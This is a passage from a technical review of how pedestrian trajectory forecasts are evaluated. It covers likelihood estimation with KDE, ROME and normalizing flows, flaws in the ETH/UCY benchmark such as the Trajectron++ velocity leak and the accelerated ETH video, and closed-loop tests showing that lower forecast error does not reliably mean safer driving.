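The usual procedure builds a separate density for each time step, which Xu and colleagues say they do for simplicity. A model whose paths jump from side to side then scores as well as one whose paths stay on one side, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian passing a tree. A density over whole paths would distinguish the two models. The jumping model gives a path that stays on the left for all 12 steps a probability of 1 in 4,096, when the true probability is 1 in 2, which raises its NLL by 7.6.

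Thiede and Brahma defend the step-by-step likelihood because some planners use a map of where people are likely to be at each moment, and for these it doesn't matter how a pedestrian got there. Thiede and Brahma also recommend reporting best-of-K error alongside the likelihood. The likelihood favours sharp forecasts but ignores the links between steps, while best-of-K error is low only if at least one sample stays close to the pedestrian's actual path throughout.

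Mészáros (2026), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, objects that forecasting each step separately makes motion planning more conservative. This could happen if, for example, a forecast gives a 4% chance that a pedestrian is in the car's lane at each of four consecutive steps. The chance that the pedestrian is in the lane at any point is 4% if the same futures are in the lane at every step, but 16% if different futures are in the lane at each step. The separate forecasts are identical in both cases, so a cautious planner that slows down above 10% has to assume 16% and brake.

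### A density over 24 numbers

Estimating the density of whole paths would solve this, but a 12-step path consists of 24 numbers, and samples become extremely sparse in that many dimensions. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 47% of samples, or about 930 out of 2,000, are within one standard deviation of the centre in both coordinates. With 24 independent coordinates, about 1 in 10,000 samples is within one standard deviation in all of them, so 2,000 samples will usually include none. Thiede and Brahma say that estimating the likelihood of whole paths from samples is unfeasible unless the paths are very short.

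Drawing more samples improves the estimate very slowly. Under Scott's rule, halving the width of the bump placed on each sample takes 64 times as many samples in two dimensions and 268 million times as many in 24. With 2,000 samples in 24 dimensions, each bump is still 76% as wide as the whole cloud of samples. Even for a single Gaussian, this makes the estimated NLL at the centre 5.5 nats too high.

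Real paths are less scattered than 24 independent coordinates would be, because a pedestrian who is ahead of the forecast at one step is usually ahead at the next. A good estimator can use this correlation, but one that places a round kernel on each sample ignores it and spreads probability over paths that no pedestrian could walk.

### An estimator made for several modes

Mészáros, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *ROME*, address the blurring and the links between steps together. Their method, also called ROME, has four steps:

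1. Sort the samples into clusters. ROME tries 199 ways of grouping them and keeps the one whose clusters are most distinct.
2. Within each cluster, rotate the axes so that the coordinates are no longer correlated, and rescale them to a similar spread.
3. Build an ordinary KDE for each cluster.
4. Add up the results, weighting each cluster by its share of the samples.

In the kerb example, separating the two outcomes before applying Scott's rule would give an NLL of about 1.47 at the 4-metre mark, compared with 1.82 for the ordinary KDE and 1.37 for the exact density. Halfway between the modes, it would give 7.8, much closer to the exact 8.45 than the ordinary KDE's 4.4.

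Mészáros and colleagues tested ROME on whole pedestrian paths using a distribution they had built. To generate each sample, they picked one of six 12-step paths with equal probability and added small random changes to its direction, length and individual positions. They then estimated the density from 3,000 samples with ROME and two existing methods, and repeated this 100 times.

| Estimator | Mean log-likelihood of new paths (higher is better) | Excess distance from the true samples (best is 0) | Difference between two estimates (lower is better) |
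|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 29.3 | 1.03 | 0.008 |
| Manifold Parzen windows | 26.1 | 1.24 | 0.016 |
| Vine copulas | −215.2 | 9.30 | 0.743 |

ROME was best on all three measures, and vine copulas failed completely. But ROME's excess distance of 1.03 means that paths drawn from its estimate were about twice as far from the original samples as a new set of true paths was, so it still smoothed or misplaced the modes considerably. The test also suits a method that begins by clustering, as ROME does, because it used six distinct paths with small variations. On a two-dimensional test with crescent-shaped clusters, manifold Parzen windows had a better log-likelihood than ROME, −0.36 against −1.02.

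The difference of 3.2 between the two better estimators is another reason for caution, because they were estimating the same distribution from the same number of samples. It amounts to 0.27 for each of the 12 positions. The last column shows only whether two sets of samples lead to similar estimates, not whether the estimates are accurate. An ordinary KDE scored 0.0005 in that column, better than ROME, probably because heavy smoothing removes the differences between one set of samples and the next.

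### Models that can compute their own likelihood

Some models need no estimate. A normalizing flow turns a random input $z$ into a path $y = f(z)$ through steps that can all be reversed. To score a recorded path, the researcher runs the model backwards to find the input that would have produced it, and computes

$$\log q(y) = \log p_z\big(f^{-1}(y)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(y)}{\partial y}\right| .$$

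The first term is the known density of the input, usually a Gaussian. The second accounts for how much the model stretches or squeezes the space around that input, because stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume. Together they give the exact density of the whole path under the model, including the dependence between time steps, with no bandwidth or sample count to choose.

However, flows have difficulty representing separate modes. A continuous, reversible function cannot split one Gaussian into two disconnected parts, so a little probability always remains between staying and crossing. *MGF* instead starts from eight Gaussians fitted to clusters of training paths, such as walking straight on or turning left. Its training loss uses only the Gaussian nearest to the recorded path rather than the sum of all eight. Leaving out the other Gaussians can only lower the density,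 so this loss can overstate the NLL but never understate it.

Exact likelihoods are also hard to compare with estimated ones. If one model reports its exact density and another a KDE, the second can score worse merely because the KDE blurs its density. In the kerb example, this difference is 0.45 at the 4-metre mark. *The Trajectron* and *Motron* both apply the KDE to their own models for this reason, although each could compute its likelihood directly. *TrajFlow*, which is a flow, estimates densities from 100 samples to make its comparison more reliable. These comparisons are fairer, but they discard the main advantage of an exact model. Publishing both scores for such a model would show how large the estimation error is.

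In *STEP*, which presents software for testing forecasting models, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) recommend that models with an explicit density supply their own likelihood. They use ROME to estimate the likelihood for the rest. Each model then gets the most accurate score available, but a small difference between an exact score and an estimated one may still come from the estimator.

### A biased likelihood against an exact coverage score

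Supporters of NLL can reply that a rough estimate of the right quantity is still more useful than an exact measure of coverage. For the pedestrian with a 10% chance of crossing, the best-of-20 errors of a correct forecast and one that put the chance at 25% differed by less than half a millimetre. If each outcome is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a KDE from 2,000 samples gives the correct forecast an expected NLL of 1.82 and the 25% forecast 1.95, a difference large enough to appear in a published table.

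The KDE is biased in the opposite direction from best-of-K. Best-of-20 favoured a forecast of 15%, whereas the KDE-based NLL is lowest at about 7%, because giving less probability to the distant mode makes the bumps narrower. For a car, understating the chance of a crossing is the more dangerous mistake. But the KDE's bias shrinks as researchers draw more samples, while the bias of best-of-K grows with K. That is a strong argument for the KDE when sampling takes little compute, provided that every model in the comparison uses the same settings.

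The argument weakens for rare events. A future with a probability of 5% will appear in about 100 of 2,000 samples, enough for a rough density. At 0.1%, it will appear in about two, and the score then depends on where those two fall and how wide the KDE's kernels are. A KDE also can't do much for a model that outputs a fixed set of paths. Schumann and colleagues left NLL out of their own experiments because some of their models produce only a few such paths.

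For vehicles entering roundabouts, they reported calibration instead, comparing the predicted probability that a driver would go first with how often drivers did. Calibration error ranked the models differently from ADE. Among models trained only on the roundabout recordings, Wayformer had the lowest best-of-6 ADE, 1.36 metres, but a calibration error of 0.50. FJMP had the highest ADE, 2.02 metres, and the lowest calibration error, 0.26.

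Zhang and Alanwar made a similar choice in 2026, even though their model has an exact likelihood. They moved the raw NLL to an appendix and assessed calibration with the coverage of their prediction regions and the continuous ranked probability score, which is the energy score applied to one coordinate at a time. Their reason was different. The model's density fit poorly, as mentioned earlier, and a better estimator would not have changed that.

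## Whether the ETH and UCY recordings can separate good forecasts from bad

Best-of-20 error and negative log-likelihood (NLL) are both averages over a set of recorded walks, so if most of the walks are easy to forecast, good and bad models will get similar scores on either metric. Critics of ETH/UCY argue that its recordings have this problem, and they have also found mistakes in how researchers prepare and use the data.

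### Under an hour of walking

Each test case covers about 8 seconds of walking, so the 54.5 minutes of recordings contain only about 400 non-overlapping stretches. Researchers can get many more cases by starting a new one at every recorded position, but overlapping cases often show the same person making the same decision.

The protocol also leaves out anyone visible for less than about 8 seconds. This might exclude someone who steps out from behind a parked van and crosses a narrow street, although a car would need a forecast for that person more than for most others.

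Finet and colleagues measured densities of 0.15 people per square metre on ETH, 0.21 on ZARA1, 0.27 on ZARA2 and 0.39 on UNIV. Even on UNIV, each person has about 2.6 square metres. Over the whole benchmark, a video frame shows 15 people on average and 75 at most. The average is about 80 in recordings from Grand Central Terminal in New York and about three in inD, which consists of 10 hours of drone recordings at four German junctions.

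### Five scenes with equal weight

The published average weights each of the five scenes equally, regardless of how many people walk through it. *MGF* lists the following minADE20 and minFDE20 scores in metres.

| Scene | MGF | EqMotion | AgentFormer | PECNet | Trajectron++ (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.39 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 1.03 |
| HOTEL | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.28 |
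| UNIV | 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| ZARA1 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.41 |
| ZARA2 | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.32 |
| Average | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.52 |

Errors on the ETH scene are much larger than on the other four scenes, so it accounts for between 37% and 40% of each model's average ADE instead of a fifth. ETH can also account for most of the difference between two models. EqMotion's average minFDE is about 4 centimetres lower than AgentFormer's, and three-quarters of that gap comes from ETH. Averaged over the other four scenes, the gap is little more than 1 centimetre.

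Weighting each pedestrian equally would change the ranking of some models. PECNet has a lower average error across the scenes than Trajectron++, but Trajectron++ has a lower error on UNIV, where the test sequences contain far more people than those of ETH or ZARA2. If UNIV counted for 60% of the total and the other scenes shared the rest equally, Trajectron++ would have an ADE of 0.30 metres and an FDE of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.32 and 0.54 for PECNet.

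Neither weighting is clearly right. Weighting the scenes equally suits a test of how a model performs in a new place, since a busy campus is still only one place. Weighting by pedestrian would give more precise averages, but those averages would mostly describe how people walk across that campus. Publishing results for each scene, as most papers do, lets readers check whether a model's lead comes from one scene.

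### A few centimetres between the leaders

The best average errors have changed little in recent years. In 2023, EqMotion had a minADE20 of 0.21 metres and a minFDE20 of 0.35 metres. The best later figures, from the 2024 and 2026 models mentioned earlier, are 0.20 and 0.31 metres.

Some older papers report lower values, but it is doubtful that these should count as records. ExpertTraj's minADE20 of 0.17 metres came from the extremely narrow forecasts described earlier. Y-Net's published scores were 0.18 and 0.27 metres, but Weng and colleagues got 0.26 and 0.45 when they ran it without maps.

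Finet and colleagues question whether rankings are reliable when leading models are often only a few centimetres apart and the recorded positions contain noise. Small gaps can also arise by chance. Suppose the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres across pedestrians. If the 2,206 pedestrians in the recordings were independent, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.4 centimetres. Before rounding, MGF's average minADE20 is lower than EqMotion's by the same amount, so on these assumptions chance could easily produce the gap. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the ETH scene has few pedestrians but counts for a fifth of the average, and people who walk together do not behave independently.

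Scores for the same model differ even more between papers. PECNet's average minFDE20 is 0.48 metres in *MGF*, 0.55 in Weng and colleagues' comparison and 0.56 in Bae and colleagues'. This 8-centimetre range is larger than the difference between MGF's and AgentFormer's scores.

### Walking straight on at the same speed

The constant-velocity baseline is a useful check on whether a benchmark requires much forecasting skill. It takes the pedestrian's last two positions and repeats the step between them:

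$$\hat y_t = x_8 + t\,(x_8 - x_7), \qquad t = 1,\dots,12.$$

The constant velocity model has no parameters to train and ignores other people, obstacles and the first six observed positions. *What the constant velocity model can teach us about pedestrian motion prediction* (Schöller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to it. *How many Observations are Enough?* (Monti, Porrello and colleagues, 2022) compared it with learned models that also output a single path. The table gives ADE and FDE in metres, with a separate average for the four scenes other than ETH.

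| Model | ETH | Other four scenes | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.07 / 2.28 | 0.40 / 0.86 | 0.53 / 1.15 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.63 / 1.25 | 0.40 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.94 |
| STT (Monti and colleagues' model) | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.88 |
| STAR | 0.56 / 1.11 | 0.37 / 0.81 | 0.41 / 0.87 |

Over all five scenes, the best learned model has an ADE 23% lower than the baseline's. Almost all of that lead comes from the ETH scene, where a fault in the video's timing complicates the comparison. On the other four scenes, the best model beats the baseline by 2.5 centimetres in ADE and 5.5 centimetres in FDE, and SR-LSTM matches the baseline.

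The constant-velocity baseline, which repeats the pedestrian's last step, also beats some older models. *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting* (Giuliari, Hasan and colleagues, 2020) lists single-path results for a plain LSTM, Social LSTM and a version of Social GAN, and all three have average errors about a third higher than the baseline's. So for several years, papers reported progress among models that were less accurate than constant velocity.

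HOTEL shows one way training can make forecasts worse. Social LSTM has an ADE of 0.79 metres there, while a simple linear forecast in the same comparison has 0.39 and constant velocity has 0.32. Giuliari and colleagues cite Schöller and colleagues' explanation that many people on HOTEL walk in a different direction from most people in the other four scenes. A model trained on those four can learn the directions people usually walk there and wrongly predict the same directions on HOTEL. Randomly rotating the training paths is a simple remedy.

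An average FDE of 0.86 metres is small for a walk of about 6 metres. A pedestrian could produce that error either by turning about 8 degrees or by walking 14% faster or slower. Most paths must therefore be fairly straight and steady.

The last few positions also contain most of the useful information. Monti and colleagues trained a version of STT that receives only the last two positions to imitate one that receives all eight. Its average errors were 0.46 and 0.93 metres, only 3 and 5 centimetres larger than those of the eight-position version. They also cite an earlier finding that the most recent time step accounted for 80.3% of the past's contribution to a forecast, and the one before it for 8.3%.

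Someone could turn a constant-velocity model into a sampling model without training anything. Suppose its 20 samples combine five directions, 7 degrees apart, with four speeds between 85% and 115% of the last observed speed. After a 6-metre walk, the final positions form a grid with gaps of about 0.7 by 0.6 metres. A pedestrian who ends up within the grid is on average about 0.26 metres from the nearest sample, which is less than the best published minFDE20. People who stop or turn sharply would end up outside the grid and raise the average error, so this model would not necessarily lead the rankings. But a forecaster needs very little knowledge to get a low best-of-20 error on people who walk roughly straight.

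A model's skill should show mainly in the remaining cases. On UNIV, an earlier model called FlowChain has an average minFDE20 of 0.54 metres, but *MGF* reports an error of 6.54 metres for FlowChain's ten worst predictions and 4.29 metres for its worst hundred. *MGF* then trained a version of its own model with added rotated copies of the training paths, to represent U-turns and sharp turns to either side. This version had an error of 1.30 metres in the ten-case comparison, more than 5 metres lower than FlowChain's. On UNIV as a whole, FlowChain and the standard version of MGF differ by only 15 centimetres. The recordings do contain walks that separate models, but too few to affect the average much.

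### Do the models use the other pedestrians?

Many forecasting models have an interaction component, which processes the movements of nearby people. According to Finet and colleagues, Makansi and colleagues showed in 2021 that most leading models capture how one person's movement continues much better than how people affect each other.

Results from TrajNet, a benchmark that includes parts of ETH/UCY and keeps the test answers on a server, fit this finding. When Giuliari and colleagues submitted their transformer in 2020, the four best published entries all ignored other pedestrians. The best entry that took them into account, SR-LSTM, had an ADE of 0.37 metres, against 0.356 for the transformer. Social GAN had 0.561, worse than the 0.429 of a linear forecast. TrajNet scored one path per pedestrian, which puts a sampling model like Social GAN at a disadvantage, but that doesn't explain SR-LSTM's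 result, because SR-LSTM outputs only one path.

Any benefit from modelling interaction should be greatest where people are close together. But in Monti and colleagues' comparison, constant velocity has an ADE of 0.52 metres on UNIV, the densest scene, the same as STAR. SR-LSTM has 0.51, and STT, which was designed to model interaction, has 0.57.

This does not mean that pedestrians ignore each other. At these densities, avoiding a collision may require moving sideways by only half a metre, and many people adjust their path slightly several seconds earlier, so the last two positions already reflect the change. AgentFormer, which models interaction, later reached much lower best-of-20 errors than the models of 2020, but its network and sampling also differ from theirs, so its lower score is not enough to show that modelling interaction caused the improvement. A more direct test would be to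 remove the neighbours from the input and measure how much worse the forecasts become, particularly for people who had to avoid someone.

### The fast ETH video

Giuliari and colleagues explain that the ETH video is accelerated, so a nominal 0.4-second step covers more walking there than in the other scenes. They kept the standard timing to compare their results with other papers, but noticed in internal tests that a shorter step reduced the errors.

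Two versions of the data are now in use. *MGF* describes them as having 10 and 6 frames per second, but its frame counts fit better with taking a position every 10 or every 6 frames of video. The "6" version contains 8,908 frames and the "10" version 5,492, a ratio of 1.62, close to 10/6. If six video frames correspond to 0.4 seconds of real time, then 12 steps cover 4.8 seconds in the "6" version and 8 seconds in the "10" version.

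If a pedestrian walks steadily in a slightly different direction from the forecast, the error grows in proportion to the distance walked, so the longer step increases it by a factor of 1.67. Published results on ETH differ by a similar factor, about 1.7 for both metrics. Giuliari and colleagues report an ADE of 1.03 metres and an FDE of 2.10 metres for their single-path transformer, while Monti and colleagues list 0.60 and 1.25 for the same type of model. On the other scenes, the two sets of results differ much less, and neither is consistently higher.

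Monti and colleagues' table may therefore mix the two versions. *MGF* lists SR-LSTM and STAR among the models that used the shorter step, while the baseline's ETH errors of 1.07 and 2.28 metres look like results for the longer step. Dividing those errors by 1.67 would reduce the baseline's five-scene averages from 0.53 and 1.15 metres to about 0.45 and 0.96, nearly the same as SR-LSTM's.

The choice of version also affects how the best models compare. If MGF's ADE on ETH fell by the same factor, from 0.39 to 0.23 metres, its average ADE would improve by 3 centimetres, which is more than its lead over AgentFormer. The improvement would come entirely from giving the model less walking to forecast.

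### A future position in the input

Trajectron++ had a more serious fault. As well as past positions, the model receives the pedestrian's velocity at each step. The early code calculated velocities with a function called *gradient* from the Python library NumPy. Except at the two ends of a series, this function takes the difference between the next position and the previous one:

$$v_8 = \frac{x_9 - x_7}{2 \times 0.4}.$$

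The model's input should include positions only up to $x_8$. If the code calculates velocities for the whole recorded path before separating the past from the future, the input velocity at step 8, $v_8$, contains information about step 9. Since the input also includes $x_7$, the model can recover the first future position exactly, as $x_9 = x_7 + 0.8\,v_8$. That position also shows whether the pedestrian has just begun to turn or slow down.

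The table compares best-of-20 results from before the correction, as Giuliari and colleagues list them, with the corrected results in *MGF*.

| Scene | Before (ADE / FDE) | After (ADE / FDE) |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.35 / 0.77 m | 0.61 / 1.03 m |
| HOTEL | 0.18 / 0.38 m | 0.20 / 0.28 m |
| UNIV | 0.22 / 0.48 m | 0.30 / 0.55 m |
| ZARA1 | 0.14 / 0.28 m | 0.24 / 0.41 m |
| ZARA2 | 0.14 / 0.30 m | 0.18 / 0.32 m |
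| Average | 0.21 / 0.45 m | 0.31 / 0.52 m |

The average ADE rose by 48% and the FDE by 16%. The larger effect on ADE makes sense because the leaked position helps most in the first few steps. But the FDE on HOTEL improved after the correction, so the leak cannot be the only difference between the two columns.

The leak also distorted conclusions about other models. In 2020, Giuliari and colleagues' sampling transformer, which ignores other pedestrians, had an average ADE of 0.31 metres and an average FDE of 0.55 metres. It appeared to be 10 centimetres behind Trajectron++, which takes other pedestrians into account. With the corrected figures, the two models have the same ADE and differ by 3 centimetres in FDE. *MGF* adds that several later studies built on the Trajectron++ code, which improved their scores, and it also uses corrected scores for MID.

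Something similar may have happened with Trajectron++ on the nuScenes driving recordings. For pedestrians, the published FDE of its most likely path was 0.014 metres at 1 second ahead, but *Smooth-Trajectron++* got 0.168 metres when it retrained the model. At 4 seconds, the figures were 0.62 and 0.89 metres. An error of 1.4 centimetres after a second is hard to believe for a walking person, and a leaked position would help most at the start of a forecast, as it seems to have done here. *Smooth-Trajectron++* leaves the cause open and suggests other possibilities, including a different version of the dataset and different settings.

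### Other differences in the data

No official rules say how to divide the ETH/UCY recordings into training and test data. *MGF* reviewed recent papers and found that they prepared the data in several ways:

- SoPhie used fewer training scenes than Social GAN.
- MG-GAN trained on all the data from the training scenes and set aside part of the test scene for evaluation.
- Y-Net and two other models came with processed files but not the raw data or the code that produced them, and their test cases do not match Social GAN's.

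Many papers nevertheless put results from these different versions in the same table. *MGF* recommends using the processed files and loading code from Social GAN, Trajectron++ or AgentFormer. This would make new results more comparable, but it keeps the longer step on ETH. A researcher who corrected the timing would have to either give up comparability with most older results or publish both scores.

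### What the recordings leave out

The ETH/UCY annotations record pedestrians' positions on the ground, but not vehicles, traffic lights or where people are looking. A model therefore cannot learn from them how someone at the kerb reacts to an approaching car. The scenes mainly show people walking among other people, and a model could forecast all of them well without having to predict whether someone will cross in front of traffic.

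The fixed overhead camera also makes the task easier. A car's sensors record pedestrians from the side, where other people and parked vehicles can hide them, so its tracks are less reliable. Monti and colleagues tested the effect of less reliable tracks by replacing the clean past positions in drone recordings from Stanford University with the output of an automatic tracker.

| Model | Clean past (ADE / FDE) | Tracked past (ADE / FDE) |
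|---|---|---|
| STT, eight positions | 0.55 / 1.12 m | 0.84 / 1.46 m |
| STT trained by imitation, two positions | 0.60 / 1.19 m | 0.77 / 1.37 m |
| Constant velocity, two positions | – | 0.84 / 1.40 m |

The version of STT that receives eight positions outperforms the other version on clean data, but on tracked data it does worse than the other version and no better than constant velocity, probably because tracking errors accumulate over a longer history. Monti and colleagues left out every case in which the tracker failed to follow someone for eight steps, so the test may understate the problem. They also used a view from above, and a car's view would be more difficult. Choosing a model by its score on clean tracks could therefore lead to the wrong choice for a vehicle.

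### Results on other recordings

Constant velocity remains competitive on some larger datasets. On the Stanford recordings, Monti and colleagues report an ADE of 0.69 metres for constant velocity, 0.72 for SR-LSTM and 0.63 for STT. On recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars, SR-LSTM is best at 0.20 metres, followed by STT at 0.24 and constant velocity at 0.29. The Lyft data include cars and other road users as well as pedestrians, so the result does not show which model is best for pedestrians alone.

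Monti and colleagues also trained STT on the Stanford recordings and tested it on other datasets. On the ETH scene, its ADE was 0.55 metres, compared with 0.54 when it was trained on the other ETH/UCY scenes. On the Lyft data, its ADE was 0.41 metres, compared with 0.24 when it was trained on Lyft. A model can therefore transfer well from one campus to another but do much worse on data recorded from a moving vehicle.

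*ACME*, a dataset that Marpally, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, addresses the small size and narrow origin of earlier recordings. It contains 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracks from overhead cameras at eight sites in five countries, about 48 times as much as ETH/UCY. It also includes 29.35 hours recorded from robots moving through the crowds. People checked the pedestrian tracks, and the positions are in metres.

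The range of countries matters because walking customs differ. Marpally and colleagues say people tend to keep right in the United States, Spain and Germany, but left in Singapore, Japan and India. A model trained where people keep right could forecast a sidestep in the wrong direction in Tokyo. They also report that models trained on narrow data do not generalise well across places and cultures. But seven of ACME's eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum. ACME is therefore a much better test than ETH/UCY of forecasting for robots among pedestrians, but not of forecasting how people behave at the edge of a road.

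STEP, testing software that Schumann and colleagues introduced in September 2025, puts 12 existing datasets, including ETH/UCY, nuScenes and Waymo's driving recordings, into one format. It trains and tests every model under the same conditions. A researcher can hold out a whole location, split the data at random, or reserve the most safety-critical cases for testing. STEP can also keep the test cases the same when models are given different numbers of a person's past positions. Otherwise, a model that needs only two positions would be tested on people who had just come into view, while one that needs eight would not.

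Schumann and colleagues say that their experiments reveal limits in widely used testing procedures and show that current models are vulnerable when the test data differ from the training data. Shared software like this would prevent many of the mismatches that *MGF* found. It could still contain a leak like the one in Trajectron++, but the error would affect every model equally, and one correction would fix it for all of them.

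### The case for keeping the benchmark

ETH/UCY is still the most cited pedestrian dataset. Finet and colleagues count 1,350 citations since 2020, compared with 1,030 for the Stanford recordings and 109 for inD. Researchers also keep finding new uses for it. In *Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several of the scenes in a game engine and used the recorded paths to teach a simulated agent to walk through crowds.

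Supporters of the ETH and UCY recordings can point out that a small, familiar test takes little effort to run and allows comparisons over many years, an advantage that Finet and colleagues acknowledge. Clean tracks are also useful because any error in a forecast must come from the forecasting model, not from the detector or the tracker.

The recordings can still separate a poor model from a good one, even if they cannot rank the leading models reliably. Trajectron++ has a corrected ADE of 0.31 metres, and later models reduced the error to about 0.21, an improvement of a third that is far larger than chance is likely to explain. In 2020, Giuliari and colleagues called performance on the benchmark "close to saturation" because leading models had errors of only about 20 centimetres, but the model with that error in their comparison was Trajectron++, before its score was corrected.

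This defence is weaker for self-driving vehicles, because a model could improve by a third on people walking along a pavement without getting better at forecasting who will step off it. Finet and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by density and by type of situation, such as crossing paths or passing through a narrow gap. Researchers could do some of this with the existing recordings by adding a constant-velocity model to the results table and separately scoring the people it forecasts badly. On ETH/UCY, those are mostly people who turned, stopped or changed speed.

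## Whether a better score means safer driving

In closed-loop tests, where a vehicle acts on the forecasts and the people around it can react, a lower forecast error has usually been a poor guide to how well the vehicle moved. Lower errors ought to make a car safer, because people who turn, stop or step off the kerb are also the ones it most needs to forecast, but only a closed-loop test can show whether they do. Researchers have mostly run these tests in simulated traffic or with slow robots in laboratories.

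### How a forecast changes what happens

Everyone in a recording has already reacted to what the recorded car did. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the recorded car did not slow down. One model forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, and another forecasts a crossing that ends 4 metres into the road. A car acting on the second forecast would slow down, and the pedestrian might then cross.

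| Forecast | What the car does | What the pedestrian then does | Error against the recording | Error while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Drives on | Waits | 0 m | 0 m |
| Crosses | Slows down | Crosses | 4 m | 0 m |

Each forecast comes true when the car acts on it, but only one matches the recording. Tran and colleagues call this the dynamics gap. The forecast affects how the car drives, which affects what other people do, which determines whether the forecast was right. But a low error while driving does not prove that the car drove well. A model that always forecasts a crossing might often be right because it makes the car slow down for everyone.

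### Eight forecasters with two planners

Tran and colleagues used SUMMIT, a simulator that places dense and sometimes unruly traffic on maps of real streets, to measure the effect of the gap. They selected ten forecasting models and let eight of them guide a car. The eight were constant velocity, constant acceleration, two methods that copy the most similar paths in the training data, two LSTM networks, and two larger networks that also use a map, HiVT and LaneGCN.

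Each model supplied forecasts to two planners in turn. The simpler one, RVO, treats the forecast paths as certain and chooses a speed that avoids them. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty by searching many possible sequences of events, and needs hundreds of forecasts to begin planning.

The driving score is the average of safety, speed and smoothness, each scaled from 0 to 1. A car loses safety points for every moment it spends within 1 metre of another road user. Tran and colleagues chose this distance because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, so the safety score measures close approaches rather than crashes.

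The table gives the correlation between the driving score and several versions of ADE. A useful version should correlate strongly and negatively with the score, because lower errors should go with better driving. The best-of-K version uses K = 6.

| Error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE while driving | −0.61 | −0.31 |
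| ADE while driving, only road users with complete tracks | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| The same, only the nearest road users | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With the RVO planner, ADE measured on recordings had no relationship with how well the car drove. Constant acceleration had an ADE of 1.01 metres and LaneGCN 0.64, but the car's driving score was 0.775 with constant acceleration and 0.764 with LaneGCN. With the DESPOT planner, the car tended to drive better with the less accurate models, a result that Tran and colleagues reject as unrealistic.

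Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap is the main reason for the mismatch. The DESPOT results fit this conclusion, since measuring ADE while driving changed the correlation from +0.65 to −0.31, while switching to minADE on recordings changed it only to +0.20. The RVO results do not fit it, because minADE on recordings did slightly better than ADE while driving, so scoring the best of six forecasts helped at least as much as letting other road users react. This is some of the best evidence for best-of-K scoring, and they recommend minADE and minFDE over ADE and FDE when a closed-loop test is impossible.

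All these correlations are uncertain because they come from only eight models. With so few, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the ten correlations in the table meets that threshold, and it is for the simpler planner.

The driving score also mixes safety with speed and comfort. For RVO, ADE on recordings was no better at predicting safety alone. Its correlation with the eight published safety values was only 0.02, and those values ranged only from 0.83 to 0.87.

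Error measured while the car drives also has a practical drawback. Researchers can calculate it only after running the simulation, and by then they can measure the driving itself. The error may still help them explain why a car drove badly.

The experiment is also only partly about pedestrians, because the simulated traffic included vehicles. Tran and colleagues do not say what share of the road users were pedestrians, and they give no separate results for them. A forecaster could therefore have scored well by predicting the vehicles' movements accurately.

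### When an accurate forecast comes too late

Neither ADE nor negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on how long a model takes to produce a forecast. If a planner runs 100 forecasts one after another, they take 0.1 seconds in total at 1 millisecond each, and 2.4 seconds at 24 milliseconds each. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres in 2.4 seconds.

Tran and colleagues tested the effect by slowing the simulation, which gave the planner more computing time for each moment of driving. The table shows the driving scores for five of the eight models.

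| Model | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long to plan | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

HiVT's ADE on recordings was about a third lower than constant velocity's, but in real time the car drove much worse with HiVT. Extra planning time removed most of the difference, but only the LSTM overtook constant velocity, and only with 30 times as long to plan. A faster chip or a planner that needs fewer forecasts could change the order in the real-time column, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison on the hardware in its own cars.

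### Robots moving among people

Laboratory robots avoid one weakness of simulation, because real people react to them. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, put Social GAN and constant velocity into the same planner on a self-balancing robot. The robot crossed a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres at up to about 0.8 metres per second in three situations:

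- three people walked naturally between the corners (20 runs per forecaster)
- one person walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot (10 runs)
- one person crossed the room, then quickly turned back (10 runs).

The table gives the ADE in metres. Social GAN supplied the planner with either one sample or 20.

| Forecaster | Natural walking | Not avoiding the robot | Turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
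| Social GAN, 20 samples | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Social GAN, 1 sample | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Social GAN with 20 samples had the lowest error in every situation, but the robot did not keep significantly farther from people or reach its goal significantly sooner. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were still not accurate enough, because errors often approached 1 metre in a very small space.

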